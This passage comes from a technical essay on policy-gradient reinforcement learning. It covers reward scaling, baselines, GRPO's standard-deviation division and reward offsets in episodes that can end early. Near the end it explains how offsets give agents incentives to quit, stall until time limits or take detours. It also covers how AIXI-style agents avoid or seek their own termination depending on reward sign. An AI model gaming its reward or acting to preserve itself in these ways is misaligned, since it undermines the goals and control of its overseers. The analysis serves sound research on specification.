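The view that these choices affect only how well training runs fits Pop-Art, which changes how the network represents values but not the task. It doesn't fit reward clipping, which replaces the sum of the rewards with something closer to a count of them, so more training would only make the agent better at the wrong task. Engineers who want stable training often treat the two methods as interchangeable.

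In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul and colleagues (2021) addressed the problem with a method that needs no clipping or adaptation during training. They found it especially useful when one network learns several targets with different reward scales or discount factors, because the larger targets otherwise interfere with the smaller ones.

### Reward scaling in a language model

Reward scale is less of a concern when training on human preferences. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tested many of PPO's implementation details on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model, including reward scaling, which here means dividing each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum. Training went much the same with and without scaling, and scaling did not stop the policy from drifting into repetitive patterns that the reward model overrated. Engstrom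 and co-authors had earlier found the same method valuable in other PPO tasks.

The difference may have several causes. All the rewards came from one reward model, so one step size did not have to suit 57 games. Common optimizers such as Adam divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels most of the effect of a constant factor. The comparison also seems to have run without a KL penalty, whose relative weight would have changed with the reward scale.

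Subtracting the mean reward, dividing by the standard deviation and then clipping the result to a fixed range did steady the training. Clipping the advantages tightly had a similar effect. With looser limits, the policy changed more and reached higher rewards late in training, but Zheng and colleagues warn that higher rewards did not mean better responses in human evaluation. They recommend loose clipping together with other constraints, especially a KL penalty.

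This result is sometimes useful as reassurance that reward scale is a minor detail, which is probably true for a constant factor. But the version that helped includes clipping, which can give a good response and an excellent one the same reward. The result also comes from only one model size and one family of reward models.

### A baseline that decides which action wins

Everything so far concerns the value network or the size of the updates. A baseline acts directly on the policy. In the standard account, it reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing the expected gradient. If that were its only effect, two baselines that produce equally noisy gradients should train the policy equally well.

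Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested this on a three-armed bandit, a task with a single state where each episode is one choice among three actions, or arms. The arms give fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy keeps one score θ for each arm and picks arms with probabilities proportional to e^θ. The scores start at 0, 3 and 5, so at first the policy picks the best arm about 0.6% of the time, the middle arm 12% and the worst arm 88%.

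They trained it with the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the policy changes rather than by how much the weights change. For this policy, sampling arm a changes only that arm's score:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha\,\frac{r_a - b}{\pi(a)}$$

Dividing by π(a) compensates for how rarely the policy samples unlikely arms. For any policy, some baseline b* minimizes the variance of this update, and moving a given distance from b* raises the variance by the same amount in either direction. The baselines b* + 1/2 and b* − 1/2 therefore give the same expected gradient and the same variance.

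The two baselines gave different results. In 15 runs with the higher baseline, the policy always ended up on the best arm. With the lower baseline, it quickly settled on a single arm, which in some runs was the middle arm. Some runs with b* also ended on the middle arm, even though b* has the lowest variance. With the policy's average reward as the baseline, the policy moved toward the best arm in every run, though sometimes slowly.

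The baseline affects how much a policy explores because it changes the sign of the advantage. If the baseline is low, almost every sampled arm has a positive advantage, so the update makes the policy more likely to sample that arm again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. If the baseline is high, most sampled arms have a negative advantage, so the update shifts probability to the other arms and the policy keeps exploring.

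This can happen quickly. Suppose there are two arms, worth 1 and 0, and the policy starts at 50:50 with a baseline of −1 and a step size of 0.5. If the first sample is the worse arm, its advantage is 0 − (−1) = +1, and the update cuts the probability of the better arm from 50% to 27%. A second sample of the worse arm cuts it to 16%, and a third to 9%. Multiplying the probabilities of drawing the worse arm at every step gives about a 24% chance that the policy never tries the better arm. In their own experiment with this baseline, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the worse arm at three increasing step sizes.

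For a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, they prove that the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong arm with positive probability, while another baseline with higher variance leads to the best arm with certainty. Any baseline between the two highest rewards works, such as 0.85. Sampling the best arm then gives an advantage of 0.15, which raises its probability. Sampling either of the others gives −0.15 or −0.85, which lowers the sampled arm's probability, so every update makes the best arm more likely. In practice nobody knows the two highest rewards in advance, so the proof clarifies the role of variance but doesn't give a usable method for choosing a baseline.

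The pattern also appeared in a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with the best goal in the farthest room. Over 50 runs, low baselines made the policy nearly deterministic sooner and often left it with a poor route. With a baseline of b* − 1, the policy reached no goal within the time limit. High baselines led to higher returns but kept the policy somewhat random, so it never fully settled on the best route.

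### Why the average reward is a good baseline

The policy's own average reward worked well as a baseline in these tests, even though it didn't give the lowest variance. Mei and colleagues (2023) explain why in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*. They prove that the natural policy gradient can settle on a suboptimal action without a baseline, but reaches the best policy with probability 1 when the baseline is the state's true value. With a suitable step size, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates.

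Lower variance can't be the reason, because the variance grows without limit as the policy approaches certainty, with or without the value baseline V. Each action contributes a term r(a)²/π(a) to the variance without the baseline and (r(a) − V)²/π(a) with it, and π(a) approaches zero for all actions but one.

The difference lies in what happens during a run of bad luck. Suppose the policy samples the same mediocre action over and over:

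- Without a baseline, its score rises by a roughly constant amount each time. The probability of choosing anything else shrinks exponentially. Added up over all future steps, those probabilities come to a finite total, so there is a real chance that the policy never chooses anything else again.
- With the value baseline, V approaches the reward of the dominant action. If that action has a probability of 99% and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, its advantage is at most 0.01. Its score now grows only logarithmically, and the probability of choosing something else shrinks no faster than 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so the policy eventually tries every action.

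Once the policy finds a better action, V rises above the mediocre action's reward, so the mediocre action's advantage turns negative. The value baseline thus makes updates less aggressive when the policy is starting to put too much probability on one action.

"Eventually" can take a long time. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action was worth 0.97, but the policy initially chose the second-best, worth 0.95, 88% of the time. It needed about 8 million updates to stop favoring that action. An ordinary training run would have ended long before then. The guarantee also assumes access to the exact value of each state, which no real program has.

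### Is a policy that committed early just badly trained?

These results challenge the second view. It is still right that the baseline doesn't change the optimum, since the first arm of the bandit is best under every baseline. A defender can add that the runs stuck on the middle arm are simply failed runs, and that smaller steps or more exploration would have prevented the failure, just as a better step size does when training a value network.

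But more training helps only a slow learner, which keeps getting the data it needs. Once a policy has committed to the middle arm, it no longer samples the better one, so further training mostly reinforces its existing preference. The deployed policy still prefers the middle arm, contrary to the prediction that differences disappear with enough training.

The usual remedies help only partly. Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy gradient, which doesn't divide by π(a), eventually reaches the better arm in the two-armed bandit, but in practice the policy could still stay near the worse arm for a very long time. A bonus for randomness keeps the policy from committing to a bad action, but also stops it from committing fully to a good one.

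The second view seems right about the objective but wrong that the choice therefore makes no difference to what the policy learns. It is less clear how often this matters in large models, because the proofs cover small tables of actions and nobody deliberately trains a language model with a baseline of −1. RLOO and GRPO use group averages, which estimate the value baseline and should share some of its protection.

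However, a baseline can become too low by accident. In the PPO example in the first section, the rewards jumped by 10 before the value network had adjusted, so the update pushed up all four responses, including three wrong ones. The reward offset caused this committal behaviour. An offset of −10 would have pushed all four down. By the time the value network adjusts, the policy may already be noticeably more or less random.

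### Responses from an older policy

The committal cycle occurs only when a policy learns solely from its own choices. Chung and colleagues show that sampling actions from a separate policy, μ, can stop it. They use importance sampling, which weights each sample by π(a)/μ(a), the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under μ. With this weighting, training converges to the best action with any bounded baseline, provided μ keeps trying every action often enough.

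Generating responses is slow, so language-model training often reuses responses from an earlier version of the model. These responses are off-policy, meaning they come from a different policy than the one being trained. Without importance weighting to correct for that difference, the baseline no longer drops out of the expected gradient.

The two-action policy from the previous section chooses A 80% of the time, and the gradients of its log probability are 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. Suppose the data come from an older version that chose A only 50% of the time. The average gradient over these data is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3 instead of zero, so subtracting a baseline b adds 0.3b to the update. A baseline of 1 pushes the probability of A up, further from the old policy, while a baseline of −1 pushes it back toward 50%. Weighting each sample by the ratio of its current probability to its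 old one, which is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, makes the average zero again.

In general, the baseline adds b times the gradient of the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. A low baseline therefore works like a reward for imitating the old data, and a high one like a reward for moving away from it. More data of the same kind won't average this out, so the baseline has changed the objective and the second view no longer applies. PPO's probability ratio supplies the missing weight for each token, but clipping removes some tokens from the update, so the baseline's effect can fail to cancel completely.

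### Quantile baselines

The baseline can also be a quantile of the group's rewards, such as the median. With right-or-wrong rewards, the median is usually 0 or 1, which changes which responses contribute to the update. If one of five responses is correct, the median is 0, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones get 0. If four of five are correct, the median is 1, so the wrong response gets −1 and the correct ones get 0. With the group mean as the baseline, all five responses would get a nonzero advantage in both cases.

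The quantile sets the success rate at which training switches from making correct responses more likely to making incorrect ones less likely. In a large group, the 80% quantile becomes 1 once more than 20% of the responses are correct. On prompts above that success rate, training only lowers the probability of incorrect responses, which spreads probability over other responses, including some the policy has never sampled. With a low quantile, training on most prompts only raises the probability of correct responses, which concentrates the policy on answers it has already found. An engineer could use the quantile to control how quickly a policy concentrates on those answers.

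If the quantile comes from independent responses, the expected gradient stays the same at every setting. If it comes from the whole group, it depends on the response under evaluation, and this dependence does more damage than it does with the mean. For the mean of five responses, it multiplies the expected update by 0.8 on every prompt, which a higher learning rate undoes. For the median of five, a response changes the baseline only when exactly two of the other four are correct. If p is the model's success rate on the prompt, the factor is

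$$1 - 6p^2(1-p)^2$$

This is 0.95 for a prompt the model solves 10% or 90% of the time, and 0.63 for one it solves half the time. The median therefore gives half-solved prompts about a third less weight than very hard or very easy ones, and no single learning rate can correct that for all prompts. Computing the median from the other four responses restores equal weights.

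## The case that standardization changes the objective

The standard GRPO method divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. Like the group-median baseline in the previous section, this gives half-solved prompts less weight than very easy or very hard ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls the effect of this division "question-level difficulty bias". When a model gets a question almost always right or almost always wrong, the rewards in its group hardly vary, so dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the advantages. Standardizing over a whole batch doesn't do this, because it divides every prompt's advantages by the same number.

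On the third view, standardization makes GRPO maximize something other than the average success rate. For right-or-wrong rewards, we can derive this objective in a few lines of algebra.

### What one group contributes

Suppose a model answers a prompt G times and gets k answers right. The mean reward is k/G, and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{G}\left(1 - \frac{k}{G}\right)} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

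Let s̄₊ be the average gradient of the log probability over the correct responses, and s̄₋ the same average over the wrong ones. Leave out clipping, the KL penalty and the division by response length. In Dr. GRPO, each of the k correct responses has an advantage of (G − k)/G, and each of the G − k wrong ones has −k/G. The update for the prompt is the average of advantage times gradient:

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[k\,\frac{G-k}{G}\,\bar s_+ - (G-k)\,\frac{k}{G}\,\bar s_-\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) = \sigma^2(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

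GRPO divides each advantage by σ, so its update is

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds exactly for any group with at least one right and one wrong answer, regardless of model size. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had already written both updates in this form in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. Bay and Yearick's main contribution is working out what the identity implies for the small groups people use in practice.

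GRPO and Dr. GRPO both move the model toward its correct responses and away from its wrong ones, but by different amounts. GRPO multiplies the contrast by σ, and Dr. GRPO multiplies it by σ². With eight responses, a group with one correct answer has σ = 0.33 and σ² = 0.11, while an evenly split group has σ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25. Both methods therefore give lopsided groups less weight, but GRPO reduces it less. The split group gets 1.5 times the weight of the lopsided one in GRPO, compared with 2.3 times in Dr. GRPO.

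### The objective that GRPO climbs

Each group is a random sample, so the objective depends on the average update over many groups. For Dr. GRPO, that average is the gradient of the success rate p multiplied by (G − 1)/G, the factor from the earlier comparison with RLOO, so Dr. GRPO optimizes the success rate itself.

In a large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's average update approaches

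$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

The equality follows from the chain rule, since the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO with large groups therefore does gradient ascent on the average of 2·arcsin(√p). Statisticians have long applied this function to proportions because it makes the sampling noise about equal at every p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives the same objective and gives a formula for finite groups.

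The derivative is the weight GRPO puts on a small improvement in a prompt's success rate. The last column comes from the finite-group formula.

| Success rate p | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, large groups | GRPO, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

(For Dr. GRPO the exact weight at G = 8 is 0.875 in every row.)

In large groups, raising a success rate from 5% to 10% or from 90% to 95% adds 0.19 to the objective, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.10. Only the ratios between these gains matter, because the learning rate can absorb a common factor. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same extra weight to prompts the model has nearly mastered as to hard prompts, although people sometimes describe it as extra help for the hard ones. If a training set contains many more easy prompts than hard ones, most of the extra weight goes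 to the easy ones.

Davis and Recht show that other common recipes also maximize increasing functions of p, and that the choice of advantage determines which function. Plain REINFORCE maximizes p itself. Training only on the correct responses, with equal weight for each prompt, maximizes something close to log p, which weights a prompt with p = 5% about 19 times as heavily as one with p = 95%. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives roughly the log-odds. Most implementations also add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, and as that constant grows, GRPO's objective moves back toward p.

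The same division also applies to every other term in the reward, including a penalty for abstention or, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out, a KL penalty.

### Silent groups and group size

At G = 8 the weights are much closer together than in the large-group limit. A prompt at 5% gets 1.3 times the weight of one at 50%, instead of 2.3 times. The main reason is that many groups are silent: all their responses are right or all are wrong, so every advantage is zero. The probability of this is

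$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At G = 8, the chance that all samples in a group get the same reward is 66% for a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time and less than 1% for one that it solves half the time. Dividing by the standard deviation would give the most weight to very hard and very easy prompts, but these prompts also produce the most groups with identical rewards, where every advantage is zero.

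The weight of a prompt also can't exceed √(G − 1), the advantage of a lone correct response in a group of G. This limit is 2.6 for groups of 8 and 7.9 for groups of 64. Engineers usually choose the group size to fit their computing budget, but in GRPO it also affects the objective. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% success rate needs only 11 responses to get 95% of its large-group update, while a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69. Doubling the group size therefore shifts weight toward prompts with very low or very high success rates in GRPO, but not in Dr. GRPO, where the factor (G − 1)/G is the same for every prompt.

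Silent groups are common in real data. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, which records Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts on each of 215,608 math problems. They calculate that 59% of groups would be silent at G = 4, 44% at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula fits well. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, so about 11% of groups would stay silent at any size.

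A poor prompt format can leave almost every group without a training signal. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. With instructions but no worked examples, the model was right 0.08% of the time. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight answers carry no signal, so a run of 6,400 groups would have contained about 40 useful ones. Adding three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then carried a signal.

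DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and fills the batch with others. Replacing them with groups from other prompts saves computation and doesn't change the prompts' relative weights, because the discarded groups contributed nothing. Resampling the same prompt until its group has mixed rewards does change the weights. At G = 8, it raises the weight of a prompt with a 5% success rate from 2.5 to 7.3 and leaves that of a prompt with a 50% success rate at 1.9. Filtering also distorts the group mean, which averages about 0.15 rather than 0.05 among mixed groups from the 5% prompt. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that standardization rescales the resulting error in the advantages without removing it.

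### How much weight moves

Bay and Yearick also used the Big-Math success rates to estimate how the division redistributes the gradient across problems. They call a problem extreme if the model solves it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. In the large-group limit, the share of the total gradient that comes from extreme problems rises from 13.9% under Dr. GRPO to 24.7% under GRPO. The share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

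The 24.7% figure overstates what happens in an ordinary run. At G = 8, the extreme problems' share rises only from 14.3% to 17.0%. Both estimates also assume that the contrast s̄₊ − s̄₋ is the same size for every prompt, which may not hold in a language model.

The G = 8 figures come from a controlled run with 6,000 simulated prompts. Each prompt had its own single parameter, which set its success rate, and the starting rates came from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the quarter of the prompts that started out hardest averaged a success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. A version that resampled silent groups was fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

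This run confirms the formulas, but it's weak evidence for the third view. No prompt shared a parameter with any other, so improving one never made another worse. Given enough steps, Dr. GRPO would also bring the hard prompts to 1, so the difference would disappear with more training, as the second view predicts. GRPO's weights are also consistently two to three times as large as Dr. GRPO's, so if both used the same learning rate, some of the gap comes from GRPO's larger steps.

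### Is the division just a step size?

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division on those grounds in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. Their argument uses the curvature of each prompt's success rate, which is how quickly the rate's gradient changes as the weights change. An optimizer can safely take longer steps where the curvature is lower. They prove that a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times its reward variance, p(1 − p). A prompt with a small σ therefore has low curvature, and dividing by σ lengthens its step.

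The proof covers a simplified model with one correct answer per question, exact gradients, and scores that are linear in the weights. It also assumes that the gradients of different prompts are orthogonal, so a step for one prompt doesn't affect another. Under these conditions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than the same method without the division by σ whenever the average σ is below 0.4. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average σ fell to about 0.19.

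Their experiments support the division, at least in some conditions. They compared dividing by each group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, the three versions were level for the first 100 steps. By step 300, the per-group version led the undivided one in training accuracy by about 3 percentage points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. It also beat the batch-wide version, so a larger overall step size can't explain the gain. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the results depended on the training set. On harder problems, the per-group version led again, in a single run. On a set the model had already largely solved, the three versions ended within one standard deviation of each other over three runs.

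So there is a real case for the division as a way to speed up training. But whether it is only a step size depends on the orthogonality assumption. Let Jᵢ be the success rate on prompt i. Training without the division comes to rest where the gradients of the prompts cancel, and GRPO comes to rest where the divided gradients cancel:

$$\sum_i \nabla J_i = 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_i \frac{\nabla J_i}{\sigma_i} = 0$$

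If the prompts' gradients are orthogonal, they can't cancel each other, so both conditions require every gradient to be zero. If two prompts push the same weights in opposite directions, the conditions have different solutions, and standardization shifts the solution toward the optimum for the prompt with the smaller σ. Ge and colleagues found that on GSM8K, the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start of training but not by the end. The step-size interpretation therefore fits the early part of a run better than it fits the final policy.

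Their alternative, IS-GRPO, avoids changing the objective. It picks each prompt with a probability proportional to its σ and then divides by σ. The two factors cancel on average, so the expected update points along the gradient of the plain success rate. On the largely solved training set, it stayed slightly ahead of the undivided version. An engineer who wants the faster training without the changed objective could try it, though the evidence so far is limited.

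Dividing by σ has a drawback even as a step-size rule. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that it amplifies noise in the rewards most for prompts with little reward variance. The lower bound on the error is about five times as high for a prompt with a 5% success rate as for one with a 50% success rate. But *GDPO* (2026) reports a case with two rewards where removing the division cut the share of correctly formatted answers from 76% to 0%.

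### When different weights lead to a different policy

Davis and Recht are skeptical that the choice of function matters much. With only one question, every increasing function of p reaches its maximum at the same point. The same is true with many questions if the model is flexible enough to answer all of them correctly, because the best policy then puts all its probability on correct answers whatever the weights. They compare the debate to the one over two standard loss functions for classifiers, which agree whenever a perfect classifier exists. They see no reason to prefer any other function to p itself, but admit that the effect of the choice is hard to guess when there are many questions.

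The argument assumes that training reaches the global maximum. Limited capacity, limited training time, and weights shared between prompts can prevent this or put perfect answers out of reach. With shared weights, improving the policy on one prompt can make it worse on another.

Suppose a model can end up as either of two policies. Policy X solves a hard question 5% of the time and a medium one 60% of the time. Policy Y solves them 12% and 50% of the time. X has the higher average success rate, 32.5% against 31%, so it ranks higher under Dr. GRPO's objective. But Y ranks higher under GRPO's large-group objective, scoring 2.28 against X's 2.22 when summed over the two questions. Longer training won't remove this difference in ranking.

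Limited training time is the most common case, since nobody trains until every prompt is solved. Two runs that weight prompts differently will therefore end with different policies. More training would remove this difference if the model can eventually solve every prompt, but the developer deploys whatever policy exists when the run ends.

It is much harder to show that any of this changes overall accuracy. Hou compared four modifications of GRPO on GSM8K with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, running each for 80 steps with two random seeds. The first divided by a constant instead of the response length. The other three kept that change and also dropped the standard deviation (which gives Dr. GRPO), dropped both the standard deviation and the baseline, or divided by the group mean instead of the standard deviation. Average accuracy over the two seeds ranged from 49.7% to 53.7% across the four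 versions, and the seeds of each version differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for a single run of standard GRPO.

Hou concludes that the differences between the variants are within seed noise. That is fair for Dr. GRPO's lead over standard GRPO, but the four-point range across all the variants is larger than the gap between seeds, and two seeds are too few to settle the matter. The comparison also wouldn't detect a difficulty bias directly, because average accuracy can stay the same while a model gets better at hard questions and worse at medium ones. Detecting the bias would require reporting accuracy by difficulty. For now, the ablation suggests that with a small model and a short run, other choices, such as the prompt format, matter more than the choice of variant.

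### Overconfident predictions

Reweighting prompts changes the optimum only if the model has to do worse on one prompt to do better on another. When the outcome is random, dividing by the standard deviation can change the optimum for a single prompt, even if the model could represent the right answer perfectly.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model states the true probability. All responses in a group are scored against the same outcome, so the standard deviation of their rewards depends on that outcome.

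Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half of the group predicts 0.7 and the other half 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 gets 0.13 more reward than 0.7. If it doesn't, 0.8 gets 0.41 less. The average difference is 0.7 × 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.41, or about −0.03, so the honest prediction has the higher expected reward. But after standardization, the better half of the group gets +1 and the worse half gets −1, whatever the outcome. Predicting 0.8 now gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, an average of +0.4. Only the size of the loss discouraged overconfidence, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. In the same way, standardization favors 0.9 over 0.8, and so on up to the highest number the model can state.

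They tested this on two tasks with four methods. The first task was synthetic, with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. In place of a language model, they used a small table that chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. The second task used the language model Qwen3-4B and data from an experiment in which biologists turned down genes with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. The model had to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in the cell, and it was tested on genes it had not seen in training.

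The table gives the calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) and the accuracy when a prediction above 50% counts as "yes".

| Method | Synthetic, calibration error | Synthetic, accuracy | CRISPR, calibration error | CRISPR, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
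| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the synthetic task, GRPO drove every prediction to 1% for categories with a true rate below one half and to 99% for the others. Removing the division by the standard deviation fixed the problem on both tasks. Clipping made almost no difference, even at very tight limits. The extreme predictions hardly changed accuracy, because 70% and 99% both count as "yes".

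The CRISPR comparison is a little unfair to GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec chose the training step with the best validation reward for the other three methods and used the same step for GRPO, whose validation reward had started to fall earlier. Stopping GRPO sooner would probably have reduced its error, but only by interrupting the drift toward the extremes.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the analysis to events with more than two outcomes. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and σ(k) the standard deviation of the group's rewards when k happens. In large groups, and ignoring the small constant added to σ, standardization trains the model toward

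$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/\sigma(k)}{\sum_j q(j)/\sigma(j)}$$

instead of q(k). The two agree only if the rewards vary equally under every outcome. For a yes-or-no event with a true probability of 0.7 and predictions clustered tightly around 0.7, the formula gives a target of 0.84. Once the predictions reach 0.84, the target is 0.92. It keeps moving ahead of the predictions until they reach 1, which matches what happened in the synthetic task. With three or more outcomes, the shift can also flatten the probabilities or move them from one outcome to another.

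Ye and colleagues tested this with GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched news articles and forecast real events such as policy decisions. They trained it with two different scoring rules, each with and without the division. Under both rules, forecasts from the standardized runs got worse as training went on, while the accuracy of the top choice did not differ significantly. Most of the decline was in calibration, again as overconfidence. So the effect isn't limited to small models or artificial tasks.

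The effect can also occur when outcomes are fixed but the model can't determine them. Each question in the synthetic task had one recorded answer, but the model was given only the question's category, so it could only estimate the probability of each answer. The same applies whenever a model has to state its confidence and the prompt doesn't contain enough information to be sure.

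## Episodes that can end early

Adding a constant to every reward, like dividing by a standard deviation, can change the objective, and it does so if the policy can influence how long an episode lasts. The earlier proof that offsets are harmless applies to episodes of equal length or a task that never ends, and many tasks meet neither condition. A walking robot can fall over, a player can lose a game early, and a language agent (a language model that works on a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser) can stop at any step.

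### The offset times the length

Suppose an engineer adds c to the reward at every step and an episode lasts T steps. Without discounting, the return rises by cT, so the expected return becomes

$$J'(\theta) = J(\theta) + c\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[T]$$

The expected length depends on the policy, so a positive c rewards longer episodes and a negative c rewards shorter ones. With a discount factor below 1, the added amount is c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which still depends on T.

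The value after termination stays at zero whatever the offset, so it behaves like a hard-coded reward.

Suppose an agent can attempt a task that takes 20 steps and gives a reward of 1 with probability p, or quit, which takes one step and gives no reward. Without an offset, attempting has an expected return of p and quitting has a return of 0, so the agent should attempt the task if it has any chance of success. Now add an offset of c = −0.02 to the reward at each step. Attempting has an expected return of p − 0.40 and quitting has a return of −0.02, so quitting is better whenever p is below 0.38. The best policy now quits tasks it could solve one time in three, and further training only makes it quit more reliably.

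A positive offset causes the opposite problem. Suppose the agent can finish a task in 5 steps for a reward of 1, the time limit is 100 steps, and c = +0.02. Finishing promptly returns 1 + 0.10 = 1.1, while wandering until the limit without finishing returns 2.0. The agent does best by wandering for 99 steps and finishing on the last one, which returns 3.0. Here, any offset above 1/95 (about 0.0105) makes wandering without finishing better than finishing promptly.

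Multiplying the rewards by a positive factor is safe, because zero times any factor is still zero. *DeepRLHacks* (williamFalcon, 2017), a set of notes from a talk by John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, recommends "Scale and DON'T shift" for rewards, because shifting "Affects agent's will to live". These are a listener's notes rather than Schulman's own text, but the arithmetic supports the advice.

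Discounting also favors short episodes, but more mildly. *SLEA-RL* (2026) describes a setting where an agent receives 1 or 0 at the end and nothing before, so the return from step t is γ^(T−t) times the outcome. At γ = 0.99, a success 20 steps away is worth about 0.82. If the probability of success is p, attempting the task is worth 0.82p, which is more than the 0 from quitting whenever p is above zero. Discounting makes a quick success better than a slow one, but unlike a per-step penalty, it never makes quitting better than a chance of success.

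### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved an extreme version of this result. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. They interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, after which it observes nothing and takes no actions. They proved that death in this sense has the same value as entering a state that gives zero reward forever.

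Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment:

- If rewards are bounded and non-negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. Such an action is worth exactly 0, and at least one other action is worth more. (The theorem sets aside situations where every action is worth 0.)
- If rewards are bounded and negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Every way of staying alive is worth less than 0.

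Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] turns death from the worst outcome into the best one. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

Keeping rewards non-negative ensures that certain death is never better than surviving, but a policy may still do better by risking death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, and each later reward counts half as much as the one before it. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Subtracting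 1 from both rewards makes the safe policy worth 0 and the risky one worth 1/3, so the risky policy is now better even though both rewards are still non-negative.

Wyeth and Hutter also question whether the missing probability means death. It could instead represent ignorance, because some of the agent's hypotheses stop making predictions. An agent could handle ignorance by assuming the worst possible future. An offset would then shift the value of that future along with everything else, so it would no longer affect the agent's choices.

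This dispute does not arise for ordinary reinforcement learning programs, because their code explicitly sets the value after termination to zero. They also learn about endings more easily than AIXI does, because they record each ending and start a new episode. AIXI only observes histories in which it survived, so its estimate of the risk on its current path falls toward zero whatever the true risk is.

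### Learned rewards with a fixed sign

Some of the clearest experimental evidence comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded behavior. In a popular method called GAIL, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the policy. The program usually turns D into a reward using either −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. Both formulas give higher rewards for actions that look more like the expert's, but extra steps add to the policy's total reward under the first formula and subtract from it under the second.

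*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before it reaches the goal. With the positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives about 0.30 for the step from 1 to 2, 0.48 for the step to the goal, and close to 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes (using base-10 logarithms). At γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the detour returns 1.06, so a reward meant to produce imitation favors the detour.

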